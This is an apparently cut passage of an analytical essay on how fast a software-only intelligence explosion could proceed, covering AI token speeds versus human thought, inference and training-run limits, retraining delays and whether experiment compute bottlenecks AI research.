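Progress towards a distant limit may still be slow. Thirteen orders of magnitude is about 43 doublings. Software efficiency would take 27 years to double that many times if it tripled every year, which was Forethought's 2025 estimate of the recent rate, and six weeks at Forethought's theoretical maximum of about one doubling a day.

Progress can slow down long before it reaches a fundamental limit, as it has with chips. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the energy efficiency of computing doubled every 1.5 years between 1946 and 2000 but only every 2.7 years afterwards, while Landauer's limit was still many orders of magnitude away. At the slower rate, a 200-fold improvement on the H100 would take about 21 years.

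The existence of physical limits is an equally weak reason to conclude that an explosion must be slow. In a simple model of growth under a ceiling, the growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling already used. If the ceiling is 10^13 times the starting level, a thousandfold gain uses one part in ten billion of it and barely slows growth. Even if the ceiling were only 10,000 times the starting level, the same gain would reduce the growth rate by 10%. Good ideas may become scarce much sooner, but that depends on how research works, not on the ultimate limits of physics.

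The forum post *What are the limits of superintelligence?* argues that self-improvement would be laborious and would eventually level off, partly because every exponential process in a finite space must. One reader replied that limits do not rule out even a one-second takeoff. The reply is fair about the ultimate limits, but the post also gives a better reason to expect delay, which is that someone has to manufacture any extra chips. Forethought considers a takeoff within minutes, hours or days very unlikely because computing power is limited and training a new model takes months.

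A ceiling can still affect the top speed of an explosion, because a higher ceiling gives progress more time to accelerate. If the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes three quarters as long as the one before, the eleventh takes about three weeks and the 44th about two minutes. A laboratory's minimum generation time would stop this acceleration long before progress neared a ceiling high enough to allow 44 doublings.

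## How much faster than a person can an AI think?

Neurons typically fire between 1 and 100 times a second, while an AI chip runs at more than a billion clock cycles a second. The popular argument that machines would therefore think millions of times faster than people is flawed, because a chip needs an enormous number of cycles to produce even one word.

### Why clock speed misleads

*Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, a 2024 post by the AI researcher Ege Erdil, estimates how fast a language model would run on Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020. Reading from the chip's nearest memory takes about 30 cycles, and reading from the next nearest takes 200 to 350. Because of these and other delays, even the smallest matrix multiplication takes about 4.5 microseconds, and one large enough to keep the chip busy takes about 100 microseconds. A language model passes each token through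 a stack of layers, and Erdil assumed 100 layers with two multiplications each, all done in order. At 100 microseconds each, these multiplications take 20 milliseconds per token, which gives 50 tokens a second. Newer systems are much faster, but they still have to run the layers in order.

A language model that wrote a million times as fast as a person would have almost no time to compute each layer. An advanced typist produces two words a second, or about 2.7 tokens. At a million times that speed, a model with 100 layers would have less than 0.4 microseconds per token, so each layer would have to finish in about seven clock cycles of an H100 GPU. That is less than a quarter of the time an A100 takes to read from its nearest memory.

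The brain can work with slow parts because each of its connections is a separate physical device, and they can all work at once. A chip has far fewer multipliers than a model has weights (the learned numbers that determine what the model does), so it has to reuse each multiplier many times.

In the comments on *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, an engineer who works on AI chips proposed giving every weight its own multiplier. For a model with 175 billion weights, that would take about 310,000 times as many multipliers as an H100 has, and the engineer estimated that the chip could run one to two million times as fast as the brain. Erdil replied that a chip with 10^15 multipliers would cover about two square kilometres, so light could cross it only about 300,000 times a second. The engineer suggested splitting the design into thousands of linked chips, but signals would still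 need time to travel between them. The engineer didn't expect anyone to build such a machine, because slower systems that share their hardware make more money from the same amount of silicon.

### What one token costs

A language model generates text one token at a time, and each token depends on all the earlier ones. The delay per token therefore limits the model's serial speed, meaning how fast it can complete steps that must follow one another. For each token, the chips must:

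- read the model's weights from memory;
- compute the layers in order;
- exchange results with each other at every layer.

Consider a model that uses 100 billion weights for each token and stores each weight in one byte. (Many large models contain more weights than this but use only some of them for any given token. Engineers call the ones in use the active parameters.) If eight chips share the work and each reads 8 terabytes a second, reading the weights takes:

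100 × 10^9 bytes / (8 × 8 × 10^12 bytes per second) ≈ 1.6 milliseconds

The model can therefore generate at most about 640 tokens a second. At the H100's peak rate of 2 × 10^15 operations per second on 8-bit numbers, the arithmetic takes about a hundredth as long as the reading.

Communication lowers the limit further. Each chip holds a part of every layer, so the chips must combine their partial results, typically four times per layer, before they can continue. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives a simple formula for the time per token:

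t = 2Eh(√N − 1) + W/(NB)

Here N is the number of chips, E is the number of exchanges per token, and h is the time a message takes to get from one chip to the next, about a microsecond. W is the size of the active weights in bytes, and B is the number of bytes each chip can read per second. More chips shorten the reading time, but they lengthen the exchanges. With 100 layers, and so 400 exchanges per token, the example works out as follows:

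| Chips | Reading weights | Exchanging results | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5 ms | None | 80 |
| 8 | 1.6 ms | 1.5 ms | 330 |
| 64 | 0.2 ms | 5.6 ms | 170 |

The model runs fastest on about ten chips, and adding more slows it down. Connecting large groups of chips in a better pattern reduces this slowdown but doesn't remove it.

Faster memory speeds up token generation less than proportionally. Erdil estimates that doubling memory speed cuts the delay per token by about 20% at most. Chips from Groq, a maker of specialised AI hardware, could read their memory about 24 times as fast as Nvidia's H100, but they generated tokens only two to three times as fast as the best services running on Nvidia chips.

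Larger models are also slower. Among models that use all their weights for every token, speed falls roughly with the square root of size, so a model four times as large runs about half as fast. Google's PaLM models fit this rule well. The versions with 8, 62 and 540 billion weights needed at least 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token. If smarter AI requires larger models, it will be somewhat slower.

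Long texts slow a model down too, because the chips must read stored data about every earlier token each time they generate a new one. For Mistral Large 2, whose weights take up 244 gigabytes, a text of 100,000 tokens adds another 36 gigabytes of reading per token. This matters for an AI that does research and has to keep track of a long project.

Speculative decoding avoids part of the delay. A small, fast model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks all the guesses in a single pass, which is possible because the guessed tokens already exist. The system keeps the guesses up to the first rejection, replaces the rejected token and starts again. A statistical rule for accepting guesses ensures that each possible text is as likely as if the large model had written it alone. Erdil estimates that if 80% of the guesses pass, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B speeds up from 35 to 71 tokens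 a second at a similar cost.

### Speeds on offer in 2026

Leading models generate roughly 50 to 100 tokens a second at standard settings. *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, a page of test results from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, lists 103 tokens a second for the Anthropic model, released in November 2026. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, reported that customers can pay double for a fast mode that is up to 2.5 times as fast, which would be about 250 tokens a second.

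Specialised hardware is several times faster than GPUs, the ordinary kind of AI chip. Cerebras makes a chip the size of an entire silicon wafer. It has 44 gigabytes of built-in memory, so the weights don't have to come from separate memory chips for every token (Er, 2026, *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast*). OpenAI's Ultrafast mode uses these chips to run GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens a second, up to 14 times its standard speed (OpenAI, 2026, *Previewing Ultrafast mode*). Cerebras reached 981 tokens a second with Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion weights. VentureBeat put that at nearly seven times the speed of cloud services that use GPUs.

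Smaller models run even faster. *Enterprise AI Inference Groq LPX vs Cerebras CS-4* (Hart, 2026) reports 2,100 to 2,500 tokens a second for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on Cerebras hardware, and 3,431 for Google's 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 on Groq hardware.

Some fast modes run on ordinary GPUs. Harris (2026), in *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast*, describes one that runs on Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs and generates tokens up to eight times as fast as the model's standard mode. Other companies are combining GPUs with more specialized chips. One such service aims for up to 3,000 tokens a second, according to Lagonsin (2026) in *Gimlet & Cerebras to deliver AI inference at speed*.

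### Comparing tokens with thoughts

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) collects almost a century of measurements of how fast people take in and produce information. Its figures for reading convert to about 340 to 540 words a minute. The table compares people with AI models, assuming three quarters of a word per token.

| Activity | Words per minute |
|---|---|
| Advanced typist | 120 |
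| Narrator at a comfortable pace | 160 |
| Reader | 340–540 |
| AI at 100 tokens a second | 4,500 |
| AI at 750 tokens a second | 34,000 |
| AI at 3,431 tokens a second | 154,000 |

Zheng and Meister estimate that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits a second, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. English text carries about one bit per character, because the next letter is often easy to guess, so a typist who presses ten keys a second produces about 10 bits a second. Very different activities give similar results. One player who set a record for solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded inspected it for about 5.5 seconds first. The cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, so the player took in about 65 bits, or 12 bits a second. Estimates for speech and reading go up to about 45 bits a second, while the senses collect about a billion.

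On the same scale, a token carries nearly 4 bits, so an AI producing 100 tokens a second produces nearly 400 bits a second. But this scale measures results and captures little of the thinking behind them. As *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains, pressing a different key counts as information, but pressing the same key harder does not, because the text stays the same. A chess player who spends five minutes choosing one of 30 possible moves produces only about 5 bits, however deep the analysis.

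Tokens are an equally poor measure of an AI's thinking, because models often write long chains of reasoning before they answer. In tests by Artificial Analysis, Claude Fable 5.2 at its maximum setting took almost four minutes to begin an answer and 44 minutes per task. It generated 275 million tokens in total, while the median for comparable models was 73 million. At the same token rate, a model that needs four times as many tokens for the same result takes four times as long.

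The amount of computation behind each word differs too. The model with 100 billion active parameters performs about 2 × 10^11 operations per token. If the brain performs roughly 10^15 operations a second, as estimated earlier, it does almost 2,000 times as much computation in the time a typist takes to produce one token. In *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, Erdil used a similar comparison to argue that AI models don't think faster than people in any meaningful sense. That goes too far, because much of the brain's activity has nothing to do with the sentence someone is typing, and for AI research it matters how soon a good answer arrives, not how many operations went into it.

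Timing whole tasks is therefore a better test. Er reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's Ultrafast mode finished a set of professional tasks 5.6 times as fast as the standard mode, although it can generate tokens up to 14 times as fast. By Amdahl's law, a 14-fold token speedup would produce this result if about 12% of the original time went to other things, such as running software tools.

### Faster copies or more copies

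Generating a single stream of text leaves most of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle, because the chip spends nearly all its time reading weights or waiting for other chips. But once it has read a weight, it can use that weight for many requests, so companies process requests in batches. This slows each request but greatly increases total output.

Erdil calculated how fast DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, can run on H100 chips. The fastest arrangement uses 14 chips to generate 215 tokens a second for a single request. A slower one uses 54 chips to serve 247 requests at 116 tokens a second each, which produces about 35 times as much text per chip. With 54 chips, a laboratory could therefore run either three copies of the model at full speed or 247 copies at about half that speed.

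A thousand copies are very useful for work that divides easily, such as reading a thousand papers or checking a thousand separate ideas, which they can do in the time one copy takes to read or check one. But if a proof has a thousand steps and each depends on the one before, a thousand copies take about as long as one. A single mind running a thousand times as fast would finish in a thousandth of the time. Copies can save some time by following several possible next steps at once and discarding the wrong ones, much as speculative decoding does with tokens, but this only helps if one of the guesses is right.

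Copies do have an advantage over a team of people when they share results. A model reads much faster than it writes because the tokens of a finished document already exist, so chips can process them in parallel. When Cerebras gave Kimi K2.6 a 10,000-token request, the model took 5.6 seconds to read it, reason, and write a 500-token answer. At the reading speeds in the table, a person would need 14 to 22 minutes just to read the request.

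A laboratory could run a few fast copies of an AI on the steps that hold up the rest of the project and, at the same time, many slower copies on work that divides easily.

### The speed advantage now, and what could raise it

At 100 to 750 tokens a second, leading models write about 30 to 280 times as fast as a person types or narrates. Their advantage in reasoning is probably smaller. If a model needs three times as many words as a person to reach an equally good conclusion, its advantage falls to roughly 10 to 100 times. The factor of three is a guess, and the true figure surely varies from task to task, but 10 to 100 is a defensible range for the serial speed advantage in late 2026. This range applies only to work that the AI can do well and that involves little waiting. In 1997, for example, chess programs on home computers needed far more time to think than the best humans did to play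 equally well.

Ordinary progress in chips would increase AI's speed advantage slowly. Erdil found that each new generation of Nvidia chips up to the H100 increased speed by about 25% at the same cost per token. At that pace, a tenfold gain takes about ten generations. Changes to the models could add more. Some designs compute two parts of each layer at the same time, which can halve the number of exchanges between chips. By the square-root rule, a model with the same ability but a quarter of the weights would run twice as fast. A model can also finish sooner by writing less, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens.

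The speed of light would allow AI to write much faster than it does now. If each token required signals to cross a metre of optical fibre 400 times, the crossings would take about 2 microseconds, which would allow around 500,000 tokens a second. Gemma 4 already writes nearly 1,300 times as fast as an advanced typist. For the most capable models to be a thousand times as fast as a person, they would need either hardware that runs large models at that speed or training methods that fit the same ability into a much smaller model.

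## How long does it take to train a new model?

In 2025, the main training run for a leading AI model took about three months. A better training method makes AI systems that do research more capable only after a laboratory has used it to train a model, however fast those systems think. Laboratories can shorten a run by using more chips or by finding methods that need less computation, but some of the steps have to happen one after another.

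### One step after another

A training run consists of millions of steps. In each step, the model reads a batch of text, usually several million tokens, and predicts every next token. The training procedure then works backwards through the layers to calculate how each weight should change, and adjusts all the weights slightly. The next step starts from the adjusted weights, so it has to wait for this one to finish. The length of the run is therefore:

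run time = number of steps × time per step

Chips can process all the tokens in a batch at the same time, so a laboratory with more chips could, up to a point, use larger batches and take fewer steps. Each batch is a sample from which the procedure estimates the best adjustment, much as a pollster estimates public opinion by asking a thousand people. A larger sample gives a more accurate estimate, but beyond a certain size, called the critical batch size, extra data hardly improves it.

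In 2018 Sam McCandlish, later a co-founder of Anthropic, and his colleagues proposed a formula for how much a model improves in one step:

improvement = maximum improvement / (1 + C/B)

At the critical batch size, each training step achieves half the maximum improvement. A batch ten times as large achieves 91% of the maximum, and even an infinitely large batch would only halve the number of steps needed at the critical size. But the critical size grows as a model improves, because detecting the remaining errors takes more data.

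Each training step also takes a minimum amount of time. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) estimated that one matrix multiplication, including communication between chips, takes at least 9 microseconds on the hardware of the time. Its simplified model has 100 blocks of layers, each of which needs two multiplications one after another in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. A step therefore involves 400 sequential multiplications and takes at least 3.6 milliseconds.

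Suppose a laboratory trains a model with 900 billion weights on 18 trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, which comes to roughly 10^26 FLOP. With 4 million tokens per batch, the run has 4.5 million steps:

4.5 million × 3.6 milliseconds ≈ 4.5 hours

A real run takes much longer because the chips also need time to do the arithmetic. On 32,000 H100s working at 40% of their peak speed, this run would last about 90 days, or 1.7 seconds per step, which is almost 500 times the minimum. Ten times as many chips could finish it in about nine days. The length of a run this size depends mainly on how many chips the laboratory assigns to it.

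### When more chips stop helping

Long before a training run approaches the minimum time per step, its chips start to spend too much of their time moving data. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about n³ operations but moves only about n² numbers, so if a laboratory splits the work into pieces with sides half as long, each piece has an eighth of the arithmetic but a quarter of the data. An H100 needs matrices of about 900 by 900 to keep its arithmetic units busy. Splitting a model across more chips also increases the traffic between them relative to the work each one does.

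Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated how large a three-month training run on H100s could be. Data movement starts to waste a significant share of the chips' capacity at about 2 × 10^28 FLOP. Past that point, more chips still speed up the run, but each one contributes less. At about 2 × 10^31 FLOP, the sequential training steps take all three months even at their minimum length, so adding chips would not help.

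Their formulas make both limits proportional to the square of the run's length, so the limits are much lower for short runs:

| Length of run | Efficient up to | Possible up to |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 2 × 10^28 FLOP | 2 × 10^31 FLOP |
| 9 days | 2 × 10^26 FLOP | 2 × 10^29 FLOP |
| 1 day | 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP | 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP |

The estimates could be wrong by one or two orders of magnitude, because the squaring also magnifies any error in the inputs. Better connections between chips might raise the limits about a hundredfold, and larger batches could raise them much further. If the critical batch size grows with training compute as quickly as the Chinese company DeepSeek has reported, a three-month run would stay efficient up to about 3 × 10^33 FLOP, though Erdil and Schneider-Joseph considered this rather optimistic. Money might run out first, since a run of 10^30 FLOP would have cost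 over a trillion dollars at 2024 rental prices.

In 2024 the largest runs used about 10^26 FLOP, and training compute was growing 4.2-fold a year. At that rate, the largest runs would have reached about 2 × 10^27 FLOP by late 2026. They would have reached the efficiency limit more than a year and a half after that. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the record computing capacity at a single data-centre site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

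Yet many leading models still use much less computation than the trend implied. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic's Sam McCandlish wrote in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP, and that many took far less. A commenter on backslashN's post about this figure pointed out that "most" allows exceptions, so the largest models, such as Claude Mythos and Fable, may have used more. A model below 10^26 FLOP is at least 200 times below the efficiency limit for a three-month run, so the limit mainly affects how short its training run can be.

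### Waiting for tasks to finish

Reinforcement learning, the later training on tasks, involves another kind of wait because the model has to write its own attempt at a task, one token after another, and a program can usually score the attempt only when it is complete. In the main run, the text already exists, so chips can process millions of tokens at once.

At 100 tokens a second, a model takes about 17 minutes to write a 100,000-token attempt at a task. If training needs 1,000 rounds of attempts and each round starts from the model produced by the previous round, generating the attempts takes about 12 days. If each attempt also includes a day of running software or waiting for an experiment, 1,000 rounds take almost three years. With more chips, the model can make thousands of attempts in each round and learn more per round, but each round still takes as long.

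Laboratories can reduce the wait in several ways, each with a drawback. They can start the next round before the slowest attempts finish, but those attempts come from an outdated version of the model. They can score intermediate steps, but a step that looks promising may not lead to a successful result. Or they can train on short tasks and rely on the skills carrying over to long ones, which may work better for some skills than others. A program can check within minutes whether new code runs faster, but finding out whether a research direction was worth pursuing may take months.

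A related objection to a fast explosion is that today's methods would need millions of recorded attempts at every job, which could take years or decades to collect. Forethought looked for strong data bottlenecks of this kind and doubted that they would stop an explosion from accelerating. The objection is weaker for a software-only explosion than for jobs in the physical world, because much of the work is programming, which generates its own data quickly.

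### How often new models appear

In early 2025, one to two years typically passed between a company's leading models. New models now appear much more often. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives measurements for 13 OpenAI models going back to GPT-3.5, which came out in 2022, or roughly one model every four months. Anthropic's data includes three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, according to 机器之心.

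The intervals between model releases don't show how long a training run takes, because several models can come from the same main run with different further training, and runs can overlap. A laboratory that starts a three-month run every month will finish one every month, but a method that its AI invents today still takes at least three months to reach a finished model. The generation time of the improvement loop includes that whole delay.

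Pachocki's measurements do show that the results of the main run have been improving faster. They track pretraining loss, which measures how poorly a model predicts text after its main run and before reinforcement learning. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the logarithmic form of this measure fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Larger runs, better methods or better data could each have contributed. OpenAI measured the loss on its own code, so the trend may differ for other kinds of text.

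### Shorter runs or stronger models

Better algorithms let a laboratory train models faster, train more capable ones, or do some of both. If its methods become ten times as efficient, it can train an equally capable model in 9 days instead of 90, or spend the full 90 days on a model with ten times the effective compute. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, gives an example of doing both, in which a 30-fold efficiency gain makes runs three times shorter and still provides ten times the effective compute.

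Rapid progress favours shorter runs. Suppose a company needs 90 days to train a model with today's methods, and efficiency doubles every month. If it starts now, it finishes on day 90. If it waits 30 days for better methods, the run takes only 45 days and finishes on day 75. If efficiency instead doubled every six months, the same wait would delay the model until day 110. Companies therefore have more reason to accept long runs now than they would during an explosion.

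Data movement limits how short training runs can get. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formulas imply that a laboratory whose chips could perform 10^27 FLOP in 90 days could cut its runs to four or five days before data movement started to waste much of the chips' capacity. Newer hardware or larger batches could shorten runs further, and a laboratory in a hurry might accept the waste. If algorithms improve enough, a main run could therefore plausibly take days instead of months, even without more chips.

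### How much retraining would slow an explosion

Davidson estimated the effect of training time in a companion note, Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software* (2025). He started from a rough estimate that AI software must double in efficiency about five times before the pace of research doubles, with a plausible range from two to more than ten. If training time stayed the same as research sped up, it would take up a growing share of each cycle of improvement. To double the pace of the whole cycle, a laboratory must also halve its training time, which it can do by using one more doubling of efficiency to shorten training runs.

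With retraining, the pace of progress doubles after every six doublings of software instead of every five, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. The effect is larger if progress would otherwise accelerate very quickly. For example, if the pace would otherwise double after a single doubling of software, retraining would mean it took two.

Davidson also built a simple simulation in which AI suddenly takes over all AI research and software initially improves about ten times as fast as it did in 2025. In the version with retraining, half the computing power goes to finding better algorithms and half to continually retraining the AI. The table gives the number of months until capability goes to infinity in the simulation.

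| Software doublings needed to double the pace of research | No retraining | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

Retraining makes the explosion take two to three and a half times as long in the simulation, compared with only 20% longer in the first calculation. The simulation assumes that runs are still at their original length when research suddenly becomes ten times faster, while the first calculation assumes that automation is gradual and that laboratories have been shortening their runs along the way. Davidson concluded that an explosion in under ten months was unlikely if runs still took three months when it began, but much more plausible if they had already fallen to a month or less.

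Both calculations leave out improvements that need no retraining, so the progress they predict is too slow. The first also assumes that research and training alternate, although a laboratory can keep looking for better algorithms during a run. On the other hand, neither includes a minimum run length, which would eventually end the acceleration, or the time needed for experiments before each main run.

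### Improving a model without a new run

Some improvements take effect without a new main training run. Engineers can make an existing model more efficient, for instance by storing its weights with fewer bits, so that the same chips can run more copies. Better prompts and tools can help it complete tasks it would otherwise fail. Further training, mostly reinforcement learning, can add skills or strengthen existing ones.

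Further training has produced large gains. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), which summarizes an article by Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, gives pretraining losses (lower means better predictions) alongside scores on a general capability index that Anthropic uses.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
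| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A laboratory can make considerable progress between main training runs. OpenAI's o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss, while GPT-4.5, which had a much better main training run, scored only 10 points higher than GPT-4o. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly equal losses, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140.

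Nobody knows exactly how far a model can be improved without a new main training run. Eth and Davidson cite an analysis in which single improvements of this kind were often worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and occasionally about a hundredfold. Counted in doublings, a fivefold gain covers about a quarter of the thousandfold leap from GPT-2 to GPT-3, and a hundredfold gain about two thirds. But these gains apply to particular kinds of task and often overlap, so multiplying them would exaggerate the total. Several improvements might add up to one leap of that size in areas such as programming, but a series of such leaps across all the skills that research requires would probably need new main runs.

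Avoiding a new main run doesn't always save much time, either. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and o3 in April 2025, so those 22 points took 11 months. Much of that time went into developing the methods, and faster AI researchers could shorten that work. But Eth and Davidson noted in 2025 that the later stages of training were getting longer and more important, and reinforcement learning on tasks that take days could eventually last longer than the main run.

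## Does the need to run experiments slow AI research down?

AI researchers can rarely tell by reasoning alone whether an idea will improve a model, so they have to test it on chips. During a software-only explosion, AI systems could do thousands of times as much thinking as today's researchers while the number of chips stayed the same, so progress might stall for lack of experiments. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson calls this the best objection to a software-only explosion but doesn't find it convincing.

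### Where the computing power goes

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments. That share includes tests of various sizes, but also generating training data, basic research and models that were never released. Epoch put OpenAI's total spending on research computing that year at about $5 billion, but this figure is uncertain because it comes from press reports about investor documents that included projections for the end of the year.

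Two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their computing costs when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that final runs took about 23% of the research computing budget at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai. MiniMax's share depends heavily on a rough guess about one model, and would be about 12% without it. All these figures are shares of spending, and experiments probably account for a smaller share of the arithmetic because they often waste chip time on failed jobs, debugging and waiting.

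Research budgets have grown quickly. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI was projected to spend $9 billion on research computing in 2025, and that it committed to spending about $50 billion on computing of all kinds in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 total. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that compute remains "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, even though better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capabilities.

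Automated AI researchers run on chips, so they compete with their own experiments for computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months.

### A formula for labour and compute

Economists use production functions to describe how inputs combine to produce an output. The debate about experiments mostly uses one with a constant elasticity of substitution:

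Y = (aL^p + (1 − a)K^p)^(1/p)

- Y is the pace of progress in AI software.
- L is research labour, both human and AI.
- K is experiment compute.
- a is the weight given to labour, between 0 and 1.
- p measures how easily one input can replace the other. The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − p).

Let L, K and Y all equal 1 today, and let a be 0.5. Suppose p is −0.2 and a laboratory gets ten times as much labour with the same chips. Then L^p is 10^−0.2, or about 0.63. The average of 0.63 and 1 is 0.815, and 0.815^−5 is about 2.8, so progress is only about 2.8 times as fast with ten times the labour.

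| Labour | p = 0 | p = −0.2 | p = −0.4 | p = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.41 | 1.40 | 1.38 | 1.33 |
| 10 times | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| 100 times | 10 | 6.0 | 3.9 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 times | 32 | 10 | 4.9 | 2.0 |
| Unlimited | No limit | 32 | 5.7 | 2 |

When p is below 0, L^p shrinks towards zero as labour grows, and the pace of progress approaches a ceiling of (1 − a)^(1/p). For p = −0.2, the ceiling is 32. For p = −1, even an unlimited number of perfect researchers could only double the pace. When p is exactly 0, the formula becomes Y = L^a K^(1−a) and has no ceiling, but each doubling of the pace takes four times as much labour.

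A ceiling on the pace of progress can still allow very fast progress. If algorithmic efficiency normally triples every year and improvements don't get harder to find, a thousandfold gain takes a little over six years. It would take about three years at twice the normal pace, 13 months at 5.7 times and ten weeks at 32 times.

The ceiling also depends strongly on a, which Davidson treats as less important. If a company divides its budget well between researchers and chips, a equals labour's share of the spending. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If a is one third instead of one half, the ceiling for p = −0.2 falls from 32 to less than 8.

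### The case for a low ceiling, and Davidson's replies

Writers at Epoch AI argued for a low ceiling in a blog post that Davidson quotes. Economists have estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing at 0.7, which corresponds to a p of about −0.4. The Epoch writers said that if AI research is similar, a software-only explosion would end before efficiency had risen tenfold. They acknowledged that nobody had a good estimate for AI research. Estimates of p for other parts of the economy range from −1.2 to −0.15, which gives ceilings between about 2 and 100.

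A simpler version of the argument is that each new idea takes more experiments to find as researchers use up the easy ones. AI could make a laboratory's experiments more efficient for a while, but once they were as efficient as possible, progress on a fixed number of chips would keep slowing.

Davidson objects that the economic estimates typically come from cases in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by only about a factor of two, while an explosion could multiply labour by thousands or more. In the table, doubling labour speeds up progress by between 33% and 41% for every value of p, so data on small changes can barely distinguish a ceiling of 2 from no ceiling at all. Evidence from today's AI tools doesn't narrow p much either. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that a 1.6-fold speed-up in engineering makes overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast, which fits a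 wide range of values for p. Davidson's objection is a good reason to distrust the ceiling of 5.7, but it doesn't show that the true ceiling is higher.

Over longer periods, labour and capital seem to replace each other more easily. A factory with twice as many workers can't use them all well at first, but its managers can eventually redesign the work. Davidson suggests that fast-thinking AI researchers could reorganise a laboratory in days or weeks. As an extreme example, enough of them could do a neural network's arithmetic themselves, replacing experiment compute entirely. He accepts that this would never be practical, and it would waste an enormous number of chips, since AI researchers run on chips too.

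The economic estimates also count workers without considering how clever or fast they are. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at a laboratory were as good as its best employee instead of its typical one. The median guess was a factor of six. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but a sixfold gain would exceed the ceiling for p = −0.4 without any extra researchers.

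Davidson finds any ceiling below 10 implausible and doubts any below 30. Abundant labour could design better experiments, run them at smaller sizes, stop failing ones early and make all the code more efficient. A washing-machine factory has far less room for such gains. But his judgement is based partly on conversations with researchers, and he acknowledges that a sceptic could accept a lower ceiling.

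He also replies that AI can improve by several routes, such as better scaffolds or better training data, and that only one of them has to avoid the bottleneck. This works only if that route can improve AI enough, and redesigning scaffolds, for example, might not.

Davidson's most interesting reply is that K should measure how many experiments researchers can run, rather than how many chips they have. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many tests on models of a given ability. K would then grow during an intelligence explosion even if nobody added a chip.

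A sceptic could answer that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs matter, such as those that use 1% of a laboratory's compute, and that the number of these stays fixed if the stock of chips is fixed. Davidson replies that researchers may be able to learn from ever smaller tests. He also argues that the past decade is evidence against the sceptic's view. The largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of computing power, so the number of near-frontier experiments that the world could run fell sharply. If such experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and Davidson sees no sign that it did.

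Davidson concludes that p is most likely between −0.2 and 0, so the bottleneck would matter mainly in the later stages of an explosion. Even early on, though, the difference between those values matters. With 1,000 times the labour, progress would be 10 times as fast at p = −0.2 and 32 times as fast at p = 0. With 100,000 times the labour, it would be 20 or 316 times as fast. He gives a 10–40% chance that software improvements alone could raise effective training compute by five orders of magnitude in less than a year.

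### Evidence from four laboratories

Whitfill and Wu (2025) made the first attempt to measure the elasticity in AI research itself, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, and got two opposite answers. They used 27 observations, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

Their method relies on how companies respond to prices. Over this period, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' salaries. If chips can easily replace researchers, a company should buy so much more computing power that chips take up a growing share of its budget. If the company needs both in fixed proportions, the ratio of chips to people should hardly change.

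In Whitfill and Wu's basic version, the estimated elasticity of substitution was 2.58, meaning that a 1% fall in the price of computing relative to wages was associated with about 2.6% more research compute per employee. With any elasticity above 1, limited compute puts no ceiling on research output, so extra AI labour could make up for a shortage of chips.

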